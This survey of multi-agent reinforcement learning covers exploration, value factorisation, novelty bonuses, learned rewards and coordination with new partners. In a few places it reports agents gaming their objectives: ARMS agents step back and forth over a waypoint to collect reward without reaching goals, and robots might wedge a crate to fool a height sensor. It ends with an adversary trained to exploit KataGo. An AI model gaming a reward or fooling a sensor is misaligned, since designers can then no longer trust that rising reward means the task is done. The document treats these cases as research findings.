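More agents can also lengthen the wait. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) reports that in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Borowski and Marden modified the learning rule so that the time grows roughly in proportion to that number, but only for games in which rewards depend on the aggregate behaviour of a few groups, not on which individual does what. This excludes tasks such as moving a beam that needs a particular robot at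 each end.

Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on the waiting time that covers all potential games with at least four actions per agent. The bound grows as e^(4β) when potentials run from 0 to 1, and β must be large enough to separate the best joint action from all the others. For five agents with four actions each, a best joint action that beats the next by 0.25, and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁷⁸ rounds. The real wait may be far shorter, since this is an upper limit, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. They also point out that some exponential dependence on the number of agents is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding the best joint action is computationally hard in general.

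### Tipping points in the exploration rate

Designers rarely keep the noise fixed. They usually start with a lot of exploration and reduce it, and Leonardos and Piliouras show that the path can determine where the agents end up. They study a smooth version of Q-learning in which each agent's action probabilities change continuously. With two actions, the rule can take the form

dz/dt = D − ηz

Here z is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action, D is that action's current advantage in expected reward, and η is the exploration rate. The first term raises the probability of whichever action has the higher expected reward, and the second pushes the two probabilities back towards equality.

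If both hunters in the original stag hunt choose stag with probability x, the advantage of stag is 4x − 3, and they come to rest where

ln( x / (1 − x) ) = (4x − 3) / η

Suppose the hunters begin at the stag equilibrium and η slowly rises from zero. They still hunt stag 97 per cent of the time at η = 0.25, and about 92 per cent just below η = 0.279. Beyond that point the equation has no solution with x above 1/2, so the hunters switch to hare. At η = 0.28, each hunts stag only about once in 45,000 choices. Raising η further brings x back up towards 1/2 but never past it, so the hunters settle on hare when η returns to zero. The outcome therefore depends on earlier exploration rates as well as the final one, an effect called hysteresis.

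Leonardos and Piliouras demonstrated the effect in a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. Their agents started near the better equilibrium, increased their exploration, then reduced it to zero and ended up permanently at the worse equilibrium. The same thing happens if only one of the two agents explores enough. The more usual schedule, in which exploration starts high and falls steadily to zero, also leads to the worse equilibrium.

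The same process can move a team from a worse equilibrium to a better one when the better one is also risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can raise or lower the agents' eventual reward by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. If the two agents prefer different equilibria, the result depends on when and how strongly each explores.

In another experiment, a potential game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs, agents from all 100 starting points reached the best joint action after a cycle of exploration. But this was a single game, and the result does not hold in the crate game, where the robots go back to waiting as exploration declines even though the joint lift has the highest potential.

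Measuring a learner's regret would not reveal the problem, because regret compares an agent's choices with the best reply to what its partner actually did, and the best reply to a partner who hunts hare is to hunt hare. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that each agent's total regret stays bounded if the calculation counts exploration itself as a benefit, but this bound does not rule out both agents settling on hare.

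### When exploration stabilises cooperation

In a stochastic game, actions affect the state of the environment as well as the current reward, unlike in the games so far. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn action values and gradually adjust their action probabilities, with an entropy bonus of strength η. Their equation has the same form as the one above, except that D now includes future rewards. The bonus makes old preferences fade over a time of about 1/η, so an agent keeps a strong preference only if the preferred action continues to earn more.

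In one of their games, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 5. Two cooperators earn 4 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with −1. If either agent defects, the environment degrades, and both earn nothing until it recovers. At each step, it has a 5 per cent chance of recovering. The agents discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The table shows the stable rates of cooperation in the healthy environment, found by solving the equations at four exploration rates that Geng and colleagues examined.

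| Exploration rate η | Stable cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% and nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% only |
| 3 | 52% and nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% only |

At the lowest rate, the starting point decides whether the agents cooperate. At a rate of 1.5, the defecting equilibrium has disappeared, and Geng and colleagues found that every starting point with some chance of both actions led to cooperation. Heavier exploration also weakens the preference for cooperation. When each agent cooperates only 51 per cent of the time, at least one defects on most steps, and the environment is degraded about 94 per cent of the time.

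Whether exploration leads the agents to cooperate depends on how much they value future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation becomes the better choice once both agents cooperate more than about 48 per cent of the time. Exploration pulls them towards 50 per cent, just past that threshold. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold is 64 per cent, and a less cooperative equilibrium remains at every exploration rate.

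Exploration can also stop learning from cycling. In a game between two opponents with a discount factor of 0.95, Geng and colleagues found that learning without exploration was chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually led to very different behaviour. With exploration set to η = 0.1, all ten trajectories they sampled settled at the same equilibrium. Their equations assume that agents estimate values much faster than they change their behaviour, and both examples have only two agents and two states.

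### What a fixed schedule can guarantee

In a finite game, if every action's probability never falls below some positive minimum, the agents will eventually try every joint action, but they may not do so within the training budget or keep playing a good one after finding it. Log-linear learners with a shared reward favour the best joint action in the long run if they take turns updating their actions and the noise is low enough, but low noise also makes them slow to reach it.

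Heavy exploration pushes agents that gradually adjust their probabilities towards choosing at random, largely erasing what they had learned. In the examples here, where they settle once exploration declines depends on whether random play lies above or below the level at which the better action starts to yield a higher expected reward than the alternative.

| Game | Level needed for the better action | Level under random play | Outcome as exploration declines |
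|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, separate rewards | 75% | 50% | Hare |
| Stag hunt, pooled reward | 37.5% | 50% | Stag |
| Crate | 40% | 33% | Waiting |
| Degrading environment, discount factor 0.9 | 48% | 50% | Cooperation |

Designers can make this comparison in advance only if they know the rewards for joint actions that the team may never have tried. The comparison is also less informative when success takes a long sequence of actions. Geng and colleagues note that adding randomness to individual actions may not produce more attempts at a coherent plan, and may even disrupt the plans agents do attempt. A fixed schedule reduces exploration at a set time, even if the team has never completed the plan.

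## How value models and exploration bonuses steer the search

Even an agent that explores usually takes the action it rates highest. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, each crate robot takes its highest-rated action on 93 per cent of steps, and both do so together on 87 per cent. Most of the team's data therefore comes from joint actions that its value model already favours, so errors in the model skew the data. The robots tend to correct overestimates because they try the action and see the result. They rarely try an underestimated action, so that error can last for the rest of training.

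### Building a team value from individual ones

Giving every joint action its own value becomes impractical as a team grows, because the algorithm has to compare them all to find the best. Value factorisation instead calculates the team's estimated value for a joint action from one estimate per agent, so ten robots with three actions each need 30 estimates in any one situation rather than 59,049. Each robot picks its own highest-rated action, and the method works if these choices together form the joint action with the highest team value.

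The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the individual estimates together. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, allowed any combination that meets a weaker condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Here Q_i is agent i's estimate for its own action and Q_tot is the team's estimate for the joint action. In monotonic value factorisation, the team's estimate can't fall when one agent's estimate rises and the others stay the same. QMIX guarantees this by combining the individual estimates in a mixing network whose weights can't be negative. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the simulator. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

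The extra freedom helps in a game from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper by the same group. One agent first chooses between two payoff tables. The first table always gives 7. The second gives 8 if both agents then choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A sum can't reproduce the second table, and VDN estimated that table's best payoff at 6.51, so its agents chose the first table and got 7. QMIX estimated all four payoffs in the second table correctly, and its agents got 8.

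### What a monotonic model gets wrong

The crate game's payoffs violate this condition. If a robot's estimate for lifting is at least as high as its estimate for waiting, the team's estimate must follow the same order whatever the partner does. The team's estimate for a lone lift, worth −6, must then be at least as high as its estimate for both robots waiting, worth 0. If the robot's estimate for waiting is higher, the team's estimate for a lone lift must be at least as high as its estimate for a joint lift, worth 3. The same problem arises whenever an agent's best action depends on what its partners do at the same moment.

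A model that can't fit every payoff settles for a compromise. If the robots try all nine joint actions equally often, the monotonic model with the smallest total squared error gives these estimates, shown in brackets after the true payoffs:

| | Partner lifts | Partner waits | Partner steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 (−4.2) | −6 (−4.2) | −6 (−4.2) |
| Wait | −6 (−4.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Step back | −6 (−4.2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

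−4.2 is the average of one 3 and four −6s. The model has averaged the joint lift with the failed attempts, much as a separate learner would, even though the training algorithm received both robots' actions.

An inaccurate model can still lead to the right choice. If the robots could only lift or wait, the best monotonic fit would give the joint lift a value of 3 and every other joint action −4, and both robots would lift. Adding a third action that achieves nothing reverses the result, because it adds more ways for a lift to fail.

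### How exploration weights the errors

The robots don't normally try all joint actions equally often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show what this does to training. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its squared errors on stored experience, and a joint action that occurs more often contributes more of those errors. On average, the quantity it minimises is

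loss = Σ π(a) · [ Q_tot(a) − y(a) ]²

where the sum runs over joint actions a, π(a) is the probability that the agents try a, and y(a) is the return that the model should predict. The exploration policy therefore decides which errors matter. A model with a separate entry for every joint action would eventually get them all right, only more slowly for the rare ones. But a monotonic model has to trade some errors against others, and it gives up accuracy on joint actions that the agents seldom try.

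In the crate game, suppose each robot lifts with probability p and splits the rest equally between its other two actions. The best monotonic fit ranks lifting first only if p is above about 35 per cent, slightly more than the 33 per cent of random play. Once both robots favour waiting and each lifts on only one step in 30, the best estimate for the joint lift falls from −4.2 to −5.8, although its true payoff is still 3.

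Two experiments on games with the same structure match this arithmetic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used payoffs of 8 for the matching action, −12 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, with fully random exploration. The average of one 8 and four −12s is −8, and QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, raised the best payoff to 12 but used epsilon-greedy exploration, which mostly picks the actions currently rated highest. QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −12.0, the same as a mismatch.

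### Committing to one plan for a whole episode

The argument that this harms exploration dates from *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), which studied a game where two agents earn 10.4 if both choose A, nothing if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. When every joint action was tried equally often, QMIX rated "both A" at 6.08 and "both C" at 11.87, so it chose C. That choice loses only 0.4, but by a formula proved in the paper, the same failure would occur even if the best payoff were 15.

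For epsilon-greedy exploration, they derive a lower bound on the probability that QMIX learns the wrong action in a fixed number of steps. Because the bound rises with the exploration rate, they conclude that more exploration makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action. A rising lower bound doesn't prove that the probability itself rises, but Hu and colleagues found that more exploration didn't help ordinary QMIX, while it did help a version without the monotonic condition.

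MAVEN addresses this by exploring with whole plans. At the start of each episode, a high-level policy samples a value of a shared variable z based on the initial state, and every agent uses that value until the episode ends. Each value of z has its own monotonic model, so no single model has to fit every plan. One value can come to represent "both lift" and another "both wait". A team that needs ten joint lifts in a row would almost never produce them through independent random moves, but it could produce them in one episode if some value of z represents that plan.

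Nothing so far prevents all values of z from leading to the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore adds an objective that rewards the mutual information between z and the agents' trajectory τ:

I(τ; z) = H(z) − H(z | τ)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before seeing what the agents did, and H(z | τ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is large when the agents' behaviour shows which value of z they received. Since the difference is hard to compute exactly, MAVEN trains another network to predict z from the trajectory and uses its success to compute a lower bound on the difference.

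In a ten-step game with a misleading first choice, QMIX's median return over 20 random starting points stalled at 10, while MAVEN reached the optimum of 13. Mahajan and colleagues also built a StarCraft map with a short and a long corridor to the enemy and closed the short one halfway through training. MAVEN switched to the long corridor, but QMIX never recovered. Removing the objective that keeps the plans distinct lowered MAVEN's performance. As Rashid and colleagues point out, the method requires the agents to share information at the start of every episode. The agents can also commit only to plans that some value of z has come to represent.

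### Dropping the monotonic condition

Later work found other ways around the constraint. Weighted QMIX, from 2020, reduces the weight of joint actions that look poor, while QTRAN and QPLEX use more flexible value models. Hu and colleagues removed the restriction on the mixing network's weights. Their version recovered every payoff both in the game where QMIX had rated the best action at −12.0 and in a second game with a stronger false optimum.

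Without the restriction, the agents' individual choices may not match the best joint action during training. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, which the algorithm then can't identify reliably. Hu and colleagues instead use the next action the agents actually took. They also claim to prove that, under nearly greedy exploration, a model that fits every payoff but leads the agents to choose the wrong actions is unstable, so learning will move away from it.

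This proof is doubtful. In the analysis, learning reduces a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. A model that fits every payoff has zero loss, so it is at a minimum whichever actions it rates highest, and it can't be the kind of unstable point the proof describes. In any case, the analysis covers only games with a single state.

The experiments are better evidence, though they don't isolate the cause either. The unrestricted method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. But it also had the new update rule and a novelty bonus in that comparison, so removing the condition may explain only part of the gain.

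### Sampling the promising actions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues keep the monotonic model but change the data it is trained on. Their optimistic epsilon-greedy method gives each agent a second network, which estimates how well each action can turn out when partners cooperate. In its simplest form, this estimate, f, can only increase, as in distributed Q-learning.

Each agent still takes the action with the highest value in its main network with probability 1 − ε. When it explores, it draws an action with probability proportional to e^f instead of choosing uniformly. The full method fits the sum of the agents' optimistic estimates to the team's return, and gives returns below that sum a small weight rather than none.

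Suppose the crate robots' optimistic estimates start at zero. After enough joint lifts, each robot's estimate for lifting reaches 1.5, because the two robots' estimates must add up to 3. Its estimates for waiting and stepping back stay at 0. An exploring robot then lifts 69 per cent of the time instead of 33. If both explore on every step, they lift together on 48 per cent of steps instead of 11. The share of lifts is then well above the 35 per cent that the monotonic model needs to rank lifting first.

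The timing of exploration matters, however, because once the robots have settled on waiting and ε has fallen to 0.1, each lifts on only about 7 per cent of steps, even with optimistic sampling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues start with ε at 1 and lower it gradually in their larger tasks. They also begin with nearly uniform sampling and give the optimistic estimates more influence over the sampling as those estimates become reliable.

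In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, QMIX with optimistic sampling estimated the value of the best joint action at 7.8. It put all the others between −6.1 and −6.4, including the safe ones worth 0. The agents still chose correctly because the best action had the highest estimate. The mixing network was the same as in ordinary QMIX, so the earlier failure did not come from the network's limits alone.

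They then tested a task in which predators must capture prey together, earning 10 for a joint capture and losing 4 for a lone attempt. Ordinary QMIX learned to do nothing and scored zero, as did versions that explored with added noise or a curiosity bonus. The optimistic version learned to capture prey. On six StarCraft maps, with five runs per method, it won at least as often as the competing methods.

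Lucky outcomes can still mislead the optimistic network. It would overrate the sharp tug on the crate, and the robots would spend much of their exploration on it. This is less harmful than in hysteretic learning, because the main network still learns from ordinary returns and the agents use only that network after training. But the tugs use up trials that could have gone to joint lifts. The convergence proof also requires partners to have some chance of playing their matching actions, so the agents must first succeed by chance before the method can make that success more frequent.

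### Rewarding novelty

Intrinsic rewards don't have to wait for a success. They pay agents for reaching something new, even if it earns nothing in the task. The learner receives

r = r_task + β · r_novelty

where β sets the strength of the bonus. A common measure of novelty, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. One has random, fixed weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers and gets better at it for observations it has often seen. Its remaining error is the bonus, which shrinks as the agents become familiar with their surroundings.

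In a team, the effect of an exploration bonus depends on whether it rewards observations that are new to each agent or new to the team jointly. A lift can produce familiar images on each crate robot's camera even if the two robots have never lifted together. If each agent has 40 possible positions, it can run out of new ones after visiting 40, but two agents have 1,600 joint positions to discover and four have about 2.6 million.

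Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents one bonus for the novelty of their combined observations. If o is the combined observation at one step and o′ the next, the bonus is

r_novelty = max[ N(o′) − αN(o), 0 ] · √( 2b(o′) )

N is the error from random network distillation. The first factor compares the new observation with the previous one, so agents earn it by moving from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. It works over the whole of training. The second factor works within a single episode and is large when the new observation differs from those earlier in the episode:

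b(o′) = ψᵀ C⁻¹ ψ, where C = Σ ψ_i ψ_iᵀ + λI

Here ψ is a list of features that a network extracts from o′, the sum runs over the observations already seen in the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single feature that always equals 1 and λ = 0.1, the second factor starts at 4.5 and falls to 1.3 after one visit and 0.4 after ten. Multiplying the two factors discourages agents from circling one new place for a whole episode. The bonus uses combined observations only during training, and each agent still acts on its own.

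Toquebiau and colleagues added this bonus to QMIX and tested it on a task with red, blue and yellow landmarks. Two agents earn 10 per step if both stand on red, 2 if both stand on blue and 1 if both stand on yellow. One agent alone on blue or yellow earns the team 0.5, which draws agents away from red. Each agent can see only about 60 centimetres. With the joint bonus, agents learned to use the red landmarks in more than half of the 11 runs and settled on blue in the others. With separate bonuses for individual novelty, agents found red in only two runs, and many runs ended with a single agent on a blue or yellow landmark. Agents trained with QMIX and no bonus never found red.

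In a four-agent game with one narrow peak of high reward, the joint bonus succeeded in 8 of 11 runs and plain QMIX in 2, while individual bonuses never succeeded. In a box-pushing task, individual and joint bonuses did equally well. One agent could push the box alone, so the team gained nothing from searching combinations of behaviour. These results come from a small number of runs on simple tasks, but they fit the explanation that joint novelty helps when success depends on what agents do together.

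### How novelty bonuses fail

A bonus based on prediction error can attract agents to noise. If one robot's camera faces a screen of random static, every image is new and experience never makes the next one predictable. A joint bonus can make this worse, because one robot's static makes the whole team's observation look new and all the robots receive the bonus. The features ψ give some protection. Their network learns to infer the agents' actions from successive observations, so it tends to keep what the agents can control and discard the static.

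This filter can also discard important information. The robots' actions don't affect whether a crate has an open top, so the features may leave that out, and tilting an open crate then looks as familiar as tilting a closed one. Individual novelty has a similar problem if an agent can't see its partner. In the landmark task, an agent that returns to red finds nothing new there, even when its partner has reached the other red landmark for the first time.

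Agents can also lose track of a promising place. Suppose a robot explores half of a long corridor, then turns to a second one. By the time it finishes there, it has used up the bonus near the entrance to the first corridor, and nothing draws it back to the unexplored half. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment. Their algorithm records the places it has reached and how it got to each. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then tries new actions. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, it averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best.

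Returning to an earlier state is easy in a simulator that can save and restore it. A real robot has to repeat its route, and small differences along the way may lead it somewhere else. In a team, all the agents have to return to matching positions, or they will restart from a different joint state.

Individual bonuses can also make agents duplicate each other's work. If five robots each receive a bonus for rooms they haven't personally visited, all five may search the same room while the rest of the warehouse stays unexplored. A joint bonus removes the incentive to repeat exactly the same arrangement, but it also rewards two identical robots for swapping rooms, which may teach the team nothing. Five robots in 100 rooms have 10 billion possible arrangements, and most are useless.

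More novelty doesn't fix a misleading value model either. In the predator task, the curiosity bonus rewarded agents for situations where their value estimates were wrong, but they still ended up doing nothing. The bonus may have produced more attempts at capture, but QMIX still had to fit successful and failed attempts with the same monotonic model.

### When the reward rises and the task stays undone

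Designers can also replace a rare reward with a learned one that gives feedback at every step. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, train a network to do this by ranking pairs of short trajectories. If the original reward prefers one trajectory to the other, the network should give it the higher total. The probability that the model assigns to the preference is

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

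where R₁ and R₂ are the learned rewards of the two trajectories. The agents train on the learned reward, produce new trajectories, and the network updates its ranking. Abboud and Gal prove that a reward which ranks every trajectory in the same order as the original preserves the game's equilibria, provided that the environment is deterministic. A network trained on a sample of trajectories only approximates that ordering.

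They tested the method on 8, 16 and 32 agents moving through a grid with obstacles. An agent that reaches its goal receives a new one. The original reward is 0.01 for each waypoint on the agent's route. The environment adds up these rewards and gives the agent the total every 20 steps. In the first experiments, they fixed the exploration coefficient at 0.023. This coefficient is a setting of PPO, the policy-gradient method they used, and normally controls the strength of an entropy bonus rather than a novelty bonus.

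By the measure of accumulated reward, ARMS did better than training without a learned reward. But its agents hardly reached any goals. They had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint, collecting a small reward on every other step. The learned reward then came mostly from trajectories like these, and so reinforced the habit. Raising the coefficient to 0.35 gave it a wider range of behaviour to learn from. The table shows throughput, the total number of goals reached per time step, for the two versions of PPO they tested:

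| Training method | Agents | Coefficient 0.023 | Coefficient 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 8 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Independent PPO | 16 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Independent PPO | 32 | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 8 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 16 | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 32 | 0.005 | 0.116 |

In an episode of 256 steps, 32 agents trained with independent PPO went from reaching fewer than three goals in total to about 30, or roughly one each. A group of eight trained with multi-agent PPO barely benefited. The throughput figures cover only ARMS, so they don't show how many goals agents without the learned reward would have reached.

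Abboud and Gal note that stronger exploration can lower the reward at the end of training even though the agents reach more goals. A designer who chose the coefficient from the reward curve alone could therefore pick the agents that step back and forth.

### Asking a language model where to look

Novelty bonuses reward a new arrangement of robots whether or not it is relevant to the task. A language model can roughly judge what is worth reaching. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe an agent's situation to a language model, prompt it to suggest goals, and reward the agent for achieving them. This encourages the agent to practise plausibly useful behaviours before it has received any reward from the task.

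In *Choices are More Important than Efforts*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to teams. They use a language model to identify key states on the way to success and express them as conditions a program can check. For the crate robots, one condition might be that both have gripped their ends. Agents receive a bonus for approaching these states, and the algorithm records which key states have followed one another so that it can explore onwards from them. On StarCraft and simulated particle tasks, the researchers report that their method outperformed earlier exploration methods and learned about ten times faster in some scenarios.

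The search is faster because it ignores most of the joint space, which is useful when the model's description of the task is right. A language model would probably list gripping and lifting among the key states, but it might omit wedging the crate against a shelf to fool the height sensor. The bonus would then give the robots no reason to try this during training, and the designers might not learn of the flaw.

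## What training with familiar partners and opponents leaves untested

An agent's partners and opponents also limit what it can learn. Designers often use self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies of itself. Self-play needs no human data, and the copies improve as fast as the agent does. But the agent is tested only against its own behaviour. If the crate robots train only with copies that approach the crate from the left, neither robot meets a partner coming from the right. Their value estimates for that situation may be badly wrong, and training will never correct them.

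Agents that learn to cooperate by training with copies of themselves settle on habits that a new partner doesn't share. When the copies compete instead, they tend to have the same weaknesses, so neither learns to exploit or defend against those weaknesses.

### Arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine and receive 1 with the partner they trained with. Pairs trained separately have probably settled on different levers, so agents from different pairs match about one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. They could have received 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, but they learned to avoid it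 because its reward was lower during training.

Working with a new partner without any practice together is known as zero-shot coordination. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For a game with two roles, A and B, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of runs 1 and 2 as

½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(A₂, B₁) ]

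where J is the average team score and A₁ is the agent that run 1 trained for role A. If this score is far below what each run's agents achieve together, they depend on arbitrary conventions.

The gap can be very large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about the colour or rank of cards and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players who share a code can also give hints a hidden meaning. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods added the task of predicting whether a card is playable, and two used Other-Play, their alternative to ordinary self-play.

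| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners differ by less than 0.2, so a designer who saw only these scores would have no reason to prefer one method over another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner played its second card.

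### How Other-Play works

Other-Play prevents agents from relying on differences that don't matter to the game. In Hanabi, swapping the colours doesn't change the rules or the score, so the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours at the start of each training game. One agent's blue may be the other's red, so a code such as "blue means play your second card" stops working and the agents learn not to use it.

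Formally, Other-Play maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap any of the nine levers that pay 1, so an agent that chooses one of them expects to match its partner only one time in nine. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so the agents choose it and earn 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

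Other-Play requires designers to know the relabellings in advance, and some arbitrary codes still work under all of them. For example, one Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. When partners have to agree on one of ten identical levers, Other-Play can't do better than choosing at random. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents in such situations watch what their partner is attending to and use this to agree on a choice.

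Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. Yet the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. Good cross-play between agents from nearly identical training runs therefore doesn't guarantee good play with people.

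A later method, Off-Belief Learning, goes further by training agents to interpret past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that the basic version scored 20.52 with its training partners and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Its agents, which use no conventions, scored lower with familiar partners but lost almost nothing with new ones. With Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players, the two methods were much closer, at 13.10 for Off-Belief Learning and 12.18 for Other-Play.

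### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a research version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. Self-play agents did very well together, but when paired with a program trained to imitate people, they struggled to match the score a simple imitator got with the same partner.

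In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one, so it waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its strategy depended on everyone moving in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues trained another agent alongside a model of human play. In a study with 60 people, that agent did better than the self-play agents in three of five kitchen settings and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

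Agents may not need human data, since any sufficiently varied partner might have helped. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely, because agents trained in a population had failed in much the same way as self-play agents. However, those agents had all learned together, which encourages a group to settle on a single style.

### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, produced more varied partners with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved three copies of each agent, one before training, one when it had reached half its final score and one at the end, which gave 96 partners of different abilities. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. The partners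 no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode when the new agent worked with partners it hadn't trained with:

| Test partner | Training with all 96 partners | Training with the 32 finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
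| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Giving the fully trained partners different network designs recovered only part of the lost performance. An agent trained only with experts has presumably never had to take over when a partner does nothing useful.

Fictitious Co-Play also outperformed training with a model of human play, in simulation and in a study with 114 people, who preferred working with its agents. Variety among training partners may therefore explain much of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues attributed to human data, although a better human model might still help.

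Random seeds are an unreliable source of variety, since two runs may arrive at the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead searches for conventions that work badly with those already found. An agent trained to handle the resulting conventions did slightly better with people in Overcooked than expert human partners did. A low score in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, doesn't by itself show that a partner has a different way of cooperating, because a partner can also get a low score by sabotaging the task.

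### What recent results add

Training with more varied partners has not solved the problem. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, argue that earlier populations were too small. They let agents share parts of their networks, which makes a larger population practical, and report better results than competing methods in Hanabi. But Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that greater partner diversity often doesn't make agents reliable with new partners. They create virtual versions of a task in which some states are off limits, which forces partners into different and often worse strategies. They report good results with both people and other agents.

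Wolski and colleagues examined whether cross-play is too easy a test. Researchers normally pair agents trained with the same code and different random seeds, whereas independent developers would write different code. Wolski and colleagues therefore produced 22 versions of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai, varying details such as the network type and learning schedule. They discarded 11 that performed poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining versions scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

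This is reassuring about small programming choices, at least for one method in one game. It is weaker evidence about human partners, who haven't agreed to use Other-Play. It also leaves out the discarded versions, even though a developer could deploy one without noticing that it was weak.

Agents based on language models may depend less on private conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams seemed to score between the two. The evidence is preliminary, but mixing the models did not cause a drop like the one from 23.97 to 2.52. However, the unmixed teams scored much lower than 23.97 to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

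### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

Another player's mistake can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects 3 points from a competitive game and gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it expects 8 points, but the team gets only 1 because its human partner makes a mistake. This helps explain how programs trained only against themselves can beat people at games such as Go. These programs can still be vulnerable to an opponent looking specifically for their weaknesses.

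In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by self-play. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search, whose length is measured in visits, to look ahead. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

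Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have made it better at Go in general rather than at beating KataGo specifically. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers needed to run the network, but they didn't use its internal weights.

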